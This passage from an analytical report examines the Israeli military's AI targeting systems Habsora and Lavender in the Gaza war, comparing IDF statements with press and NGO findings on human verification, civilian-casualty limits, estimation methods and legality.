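The Washington Post's investigation drew on documents and more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. It describes the same formal procedure for Habsora as the IDF does, in which an analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer places those that pass in the target bank. An intelligence official told the newspaper that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the IDF's "big data" systems.

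The most serious lapses it reported concern Lavender. Before the war, a prediction that someone belonged to an armed group needed two supporting pieces of human-derived intelligence. Two people said that the IDF cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male. That person accepted that war justified halving the work but objected that "then they sometimes cut all the work".

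These accounts may matter for Habsora even though they do not describe how analysts checked buildings. The Post reported that Habsora was an "umbrella system" that took in estimates from the various algorithms. If Lavender wrongly rated a man as a militant and nobody corrected the rating, Habsora could have suggested his home as a target because of it. The Post did not trace a case of this. But its description of Habsora is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement that the tools draw on intelligence that analysts have already assessed, since some of the input would be other software's predictions.

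Those predictions were sometimes poor. An internal audit found that some of the IDF's Arabic-language tools misinterpreted important slang, and two people said that one tool was less accurate than a human officer. Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish this from references to the fruit. An analyst who opened the intercept might spot the mistake, and according to the Post, analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction. This is consistent with the IDF's claim that Habsora shows analysts the basis for its suggestions.

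Senior commanders were less able to scrutinize the machine's suggestions. Former officials said that the reports reaching them did not distinguish between findings from people and findings from algorithms. "Everything was treated as the same," one said, adding that even the person who prepared the report may not have known the difference. A commander who doesn't know that a machine suggested a target can still ask hard questions about it, but cannot give the suggestion extra scrutiny or guard against automation bias. The commander's decision is the last safeguard in the IDF's procedure, and on this account it depended heavily on whether the analyst had carried out the first one properly.

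The IDF told the Post that it was "off the mark" to claim that its use of artificial intelligence endangers lives. It said that a better ability to compile information makes the process more accurate, and that "if anything" the tools had reduced collateral damage. The reply the Post printed did not address the halved requirement for corroboration or the three-minute checks. The IDF's argument about accuracy holds if analysts use the time the software saves to examine each target more closely, but the source from the Targets Directorate had described using that time to prepare more targets.

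## Civilian harm and legality: what the IDF denied and what the sources said

The IDF and the sources disagree most sharply about proportionality, particularly how officers weighed expected civilian deaths against the value of a target. The sources described standing limits on expected deaths, each of which approved a whole group of targets at once. The IDF says commanders weigh the harm separately for every strike.

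### "Collateral Damage 5"

A source gave +972 Magazine the example of "Collateral Damage 5", a directive for targets where a strike was expected to kill up to five civilians. "We can act on all target files that are five or less," the source said. In its 2024 paper, the IDF wrote that its officers must assess advantage and harm "in relation to each specific strike, and not categorically", and that its procedures do not permit strikes "on a category basis" without individual assessments.

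A hypothetical target file lists a junior Hamas member who guards a warehouse and sleeps at his parents' house, with four civilian deaths predicted from a night strike. Under Collateral Damage 5 as the source described it, staff can go ahead because four is less than five, without having to consider how much the guard's death would help Israel. Under the IDF's rule, a commander has to consider this, and might decide that killing a warehouse guard does not justify four civilian deaths. If the man commanded a rocket unit, both rules would probably allow the strike.

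Both rules could apply to the same file if the limit were only a first filter. The guard's file would pass it, but a commander would then weigh the case and could still refuse. A security official who had worked on earlier operations described a similar process. He said that in his time a house marked Collateral Damage 5 "would not always be approved", and that approval came only if the IDF knew a senior Hamas commander lived there.

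A limit protects civilians when used this way, because it rules out the deadliest strikes, but it endangers them if officers treat every file below the limit as already decided. The first source's words are consistent with either system, since officers who are permitted to strike may still choose not to. However, the official was contrasting the old practice with what he understood the IDF to be doing now.

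Elliott reconciled the two accounts by suggesting that the IDF describes how its tools and procedures were meant to work, while the sources describe how people used them in the first weeks of the war. This explains the hurried checks well but the limit less well, because a general directive is itself a rule. If the sources are right, the IDF's published description of its procedure leaves out an important part.

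### The denials in order

The Spokesperson's replies to +972 in November 2023 contained only general assurances about civilian harm. The first known official statement on whether Habsora is lawful came on 29 February 2024. ACRI's *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System* quotes a letter in which the IDF's legal service wrote that using it was "fully consistent with the legal obligations that apply to the IDF". The quoted text gives a conclusion about the system but does not discuss how many deaths a commander could accept.

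In April 2024 the IDF replied at length to questions about Lavender from the British newspaper the Guardian. It said it assesses each target individually, that these assessments "are not made categorically", and that it "outright rejects" the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes". It also called some of the claims "baseless in fact", without saying which, in an opening sentence that appears in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) but not on the IDF's own page.

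The IDF denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, but this does not rule out a preference for striking operatives there. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes an intelligence officer who told +972 that the IDF bombed operatives at home "without hesitation, as a first option". As Elliott pointed out, the IDF also did not explicitly deny that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations.

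The IDF also said in its reply that it does not use an artificial intelligence system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That claim is harder to defend, because the speaker in the Unit 8200 speech of February 2023, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". The IDF may see a difference between ranking suspects and predicting who is a terrorist, but it did not explain one.

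The June 2024 paper repeats the April position on individual assessments, this time naming Habsora. The passage on assessments covers every IDF strike, however the target was found. The IDF has said that Habsora is lawful and that the IDF does not assess harm by category, but in none of these statements did it confirm or deny that a directive like Collateral Damage 5 existed.

### The order of 7 October

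The best evidence on the limits comes from the New York Times. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024) draws on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. They described four levels of risk in the IDF's protocols: no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten or up to 20. The level of five matches Collateral Damage 5, which makes the earlier source's account much easier to believe.

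| Date | What officers could approve |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often no expected deaths, sometimes up to five, rarely ten or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters |
| 8 October | The same, with a total of 500 civilians at risk per day; the IDF dropped the daily cap two days later |
| 5 November | More than ten only with special permission, for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat |
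| Late January 2024 | Special permission for nearly all strikes that deadly, except on the most senior Hamas commanders |

These numbers limited what a mid-ranking officer could approve without asking a superior. On paper, the officer still had to assess each strike individually and conclude that it was legal. But the October order set the same limit of 20 for a rocket factory and a lookout. Proportionality depends on the target's value, so a limit that doesn't vary with that value leaves all of the weighing to the officer. A dozen officers recalled that some of their colleagues became less strict about protocol after the attack.

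Officials described the daily cap of 500 as a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Schmitt, whom the newspaper consulted, warned that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota to fill. Airwars recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had documented in any comparable period elsewhere.

The order also helps show whether looser rules or Habsora did more to increase the number of targets, which +972's evidence left open. The IDF loosened the rules within hours of the attack. According to 11 officers and officials, the air force then used up much of the target bank within days, and intelligence units turned to Habsora and similar systems to find more. The looser rules therefore created much of the demand for new targets, and the software made it practical to search for tens of thousands of low-ranking fighters.

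The IDF acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. It said it had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the rules of law". It also argued that the scale of Hamas's attack, its use of tunnels and its fighters' efforts to hide among civilians affected which targets the IDF chose and what precautions were feasible.

The Spokesperson had made no such concession to +972 a year earlier. The concession does not quite contradict the IDF's April reply that its legal policy "did not change during the course of the war", because that statement was about who counts as a lawful target. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the limits on civilian deaths had not changed either.

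### Damage, accuracy and warnings

Critics often cite a remark by the IDF spokesman Daniel Hagari, who said on 9 October 2023, in the first days of the bombing, that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". +972 Magazine printed the sentence without the rest of his remarks, so it is unclear whether he was describing particular strikes, a choice of bombs or the aim of the whole campaign. The sentence alone is weak evidence of a rule about civilians.

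Kingsley reported that bombs of 1,000 and 2,000 pounds made up 90% of the munitions Israel dropped in the first two weeks of the war. Two senior officials said the air force used one-ton bombs to destroy whole office towers even when a smaller weapon could have killed the target. The IDF told the Guardian that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. That is compatible with the officials' account, because a guided bomb can hit its target and still flatten a house full of people.

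In the other remark, Omer Tishler said that the strikes on whole neighbourhoods were not surgical. He also said that each attack had a military target, so he was not admitting to indiscriminate bombing. His comment on roof knocking is more useful as evidence. He called it "a term that is relevant to rounds [of fighting] and not to war", and the order of 7 October had indeed made such warnings optional. Officers told the New York Times that they rarely used them afterwards.

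Two attacks on Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, illustrate the change. In August 2014 the air force phoned two of his neighbours and then dropped a small projectile on his house. Everyone, including al-Najjar, escaped. On 10 October 2023 it bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting, killing him and 20 members of his family, the youngest two months old. The IDF confirmed that it had been targeting a member of Islamic Jihad but did not say how many deaths it had expected.

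Because the target had escaped in 2014, an officer could argue in good faith that a warning was not feasible in 2023. That argument would not settle whether killing the target justified the deaths of his relatives, or whether the IDF could have waited until he was alone.

### Counting the people inside

Both a fixed limit and an individual assessment depend on an estimate of how many civilians are in the building. A senior military source told the Guardian that the estimate of remaining civilians works like a traffic light. The method behind such estimates seems to have been less reassuring than this description.

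Human Rights Watch describes a map in the IDF's southern headquarters that divided Gaza into 620 sections, each coloured according to how many residents had left, based on phone signals. According to Kingsley, the IDF compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each section with prewar levels to estimate what share of residents remained. Officers then typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as the area around it.

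Suppose 20 civilians lived in the warehouse guard's building before the war, and phone signals suggest that 80% of the people in the area have left. The file would list four expected civilian deaths. If displaced relatives have moved in, there may be 30 civilians inside, but the estimate would still be four. The strike would fall within a limit of five, and even a conscientious commander who assesses it individually would be relying on the wrong number.

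Something similar may have happened to the Malaka family in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City. Sixteen of them lived in their three-storey house before the war. By 16 November 2023 most of the neighbourhood had emptied, so the formula would have given an estimate of only a handful of people remaining. Two surviving brothers said 52 people were inside when Israel bombed the house, and at least 42 died. The IDF said it was trying to destroy a tunnel. The newspaper inferred the estimate from the formula and did not see the target file, so the case shows how the model could fail but does not prove that it caused these deaths.

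Officers sometimes used better methods, such as hacking a target's phone to listen to the people around him, or trying to trace the phones of a building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said that officers often lacked the time for this when pursuing low-ranking militants. In the April reply, the IDF said that it uses a variety of methods to reach "the most accurate assessment possible, considering the relevant operational circumstances", a qualification that allows for a great deal of variation.

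American special operations officers began warning the IDF about the model's accuracy in November 2023, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones more. According to 11 officers, the IDF rarely tried to count civilian deaths afterwards, so it had little way to find out how often the estimates were wrong. The IDF did not address questions about the model in its statement to the New York Times.

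In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found further evidence in data that the IDF had apparently published by mistake in the code of its evacuation website. The data covered the same 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the IDF used the data for.

Habsora did not necessarily do any of this. +972 Magazine wrote that automated systems like Habsora help officers with "calculating potential casualties", but Schmitt places that step later in the process. The magazine may have grouped several tools together. Elliott discusses another tool, Fire Factory. Mimran and Dahan describe it as combining target development with the analysis of which weapons to use. Elliott thinks intelligence and operations staff should keep these tasks apart, so that the people planning strikes do not shape the intelligence. Cox, the former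 military lawyer, replied that the two groups work together for good reason and that separating them would put more civilians at risk.

### The casualty database

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, compared an Israeli Military Intelligence database with the Gaza Health Ministry's death toll. The database listed 47,653 people whom Military Intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025, it recorded about 8,900 of them as dead, 7,330 with certainty and 1,570 as probable. The ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. If all the others were civilians, they made up 83% of the dead.

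That assumption is weak because the database leaves out operatives whom the IDF killed but could not name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. The true number of dead fighters was therefore probably higher. In January 2025 Herzi Halevi, the outgoing chief of staff, claimed 20,000. Even with that figure, civilians would make up about 62% of the same 53,000 deaths. The intelligence sources doubted such totals, and one called an earlier figure of 17,000 "tall tales" from the command responsible for Gaza. The ministry's total may also be too low, which would raise the civilian share if most of the missing dead were civilians.

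The IDF gave two different answers. In July it told +972 and Local Call that counting dead militants was "a complex intelligence process", and did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, it said it wanted to "rephrase" its response, then called the figures "incorrect" and said they did not reflect the data in its systems. The second answer was a specific denial, but the IDF offered no figures of its own and had already confirmed that the database existed.

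The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) used data from the conflict monitor Acled to report an even higher civilian share of deaths for the months after Israel resumed its offensive in March 2025. Neither calculation separates air strikes from shootings on the ground, or strikes on targets Habsora suggested from other strikes. Still, they make it very hard to believe that the IDF's November 2023 promise of "minimal harm to those not involved" describes the war as a whole.

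### Lawful tools and unlawful strikes

International law sets no acceptable ratio of civilian to military deaths. The legality of each attack depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, as the IDF pointed out in its April reply. High casualties can therefore suggest that something went wrong with the IDF's decisions, but they do not prove that any particular strike was illegal.

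Habsora's suggestion to an analyst is not an attack, so it cannot be disproportionate by itself. If Schmitt's description for the Lieber Institute is accurate, people later verify the suggestion and estimate the harm, and the lawfulness of a strike depends mainly on how well they do so. The IDF's lawyers could be right that using Habsora is compatible with the law even if officers relied on it carelessly in many cases.

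Human Rights Watch is more critical of the tool. It argues that Habsora is in effect used to decide which structures are civilian and which are military, a distinction the law requires the attacker to make. It also thinks the software probably learns in a way that involves a good deal of guesswork, while the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian. But it concluded only that the IDF's digital tools risk violations, and said it had been unable to document when and where the IDF used them. Human Rights Watch (2024) had sent the military detailed questions on 13 May and received no answer.

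On 31 October 2023, four munitions struck the Engineers' Building, near the Nuseirat refugee camp, within about ten seconds and without warning. Witnesses said that at least 350 people were staying there, many displaced from other parts of Gaza. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that the strike killed 106 civilians and called it an apparent war crime. It relied on witnesses, satellite images, photographs and videos because Israel would not let its researchers into Gaza. Its conclusion did not depend on whether Habsora had suggested the building, because a strike can be unlawful even if the tool used to choose the target is lawful.

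ACRI tried to have someone outside the military examine the system itself. It had asked the military's lawyers to do so in December 2023, and The Jerusalem Post expected a petition to Israel's High Court if the answer was unsatisfactory. The answer in February 2024 did not satisfy ACRI, so on 17 April it and the Akevot Institute, an Israeli research group, wrote to the Attorney General, the government's chief legal officer, to demand that an independent team investigate the IDF's use of Habsora. ACRI's account of the case ends with that letter and mentions no reply or petition.
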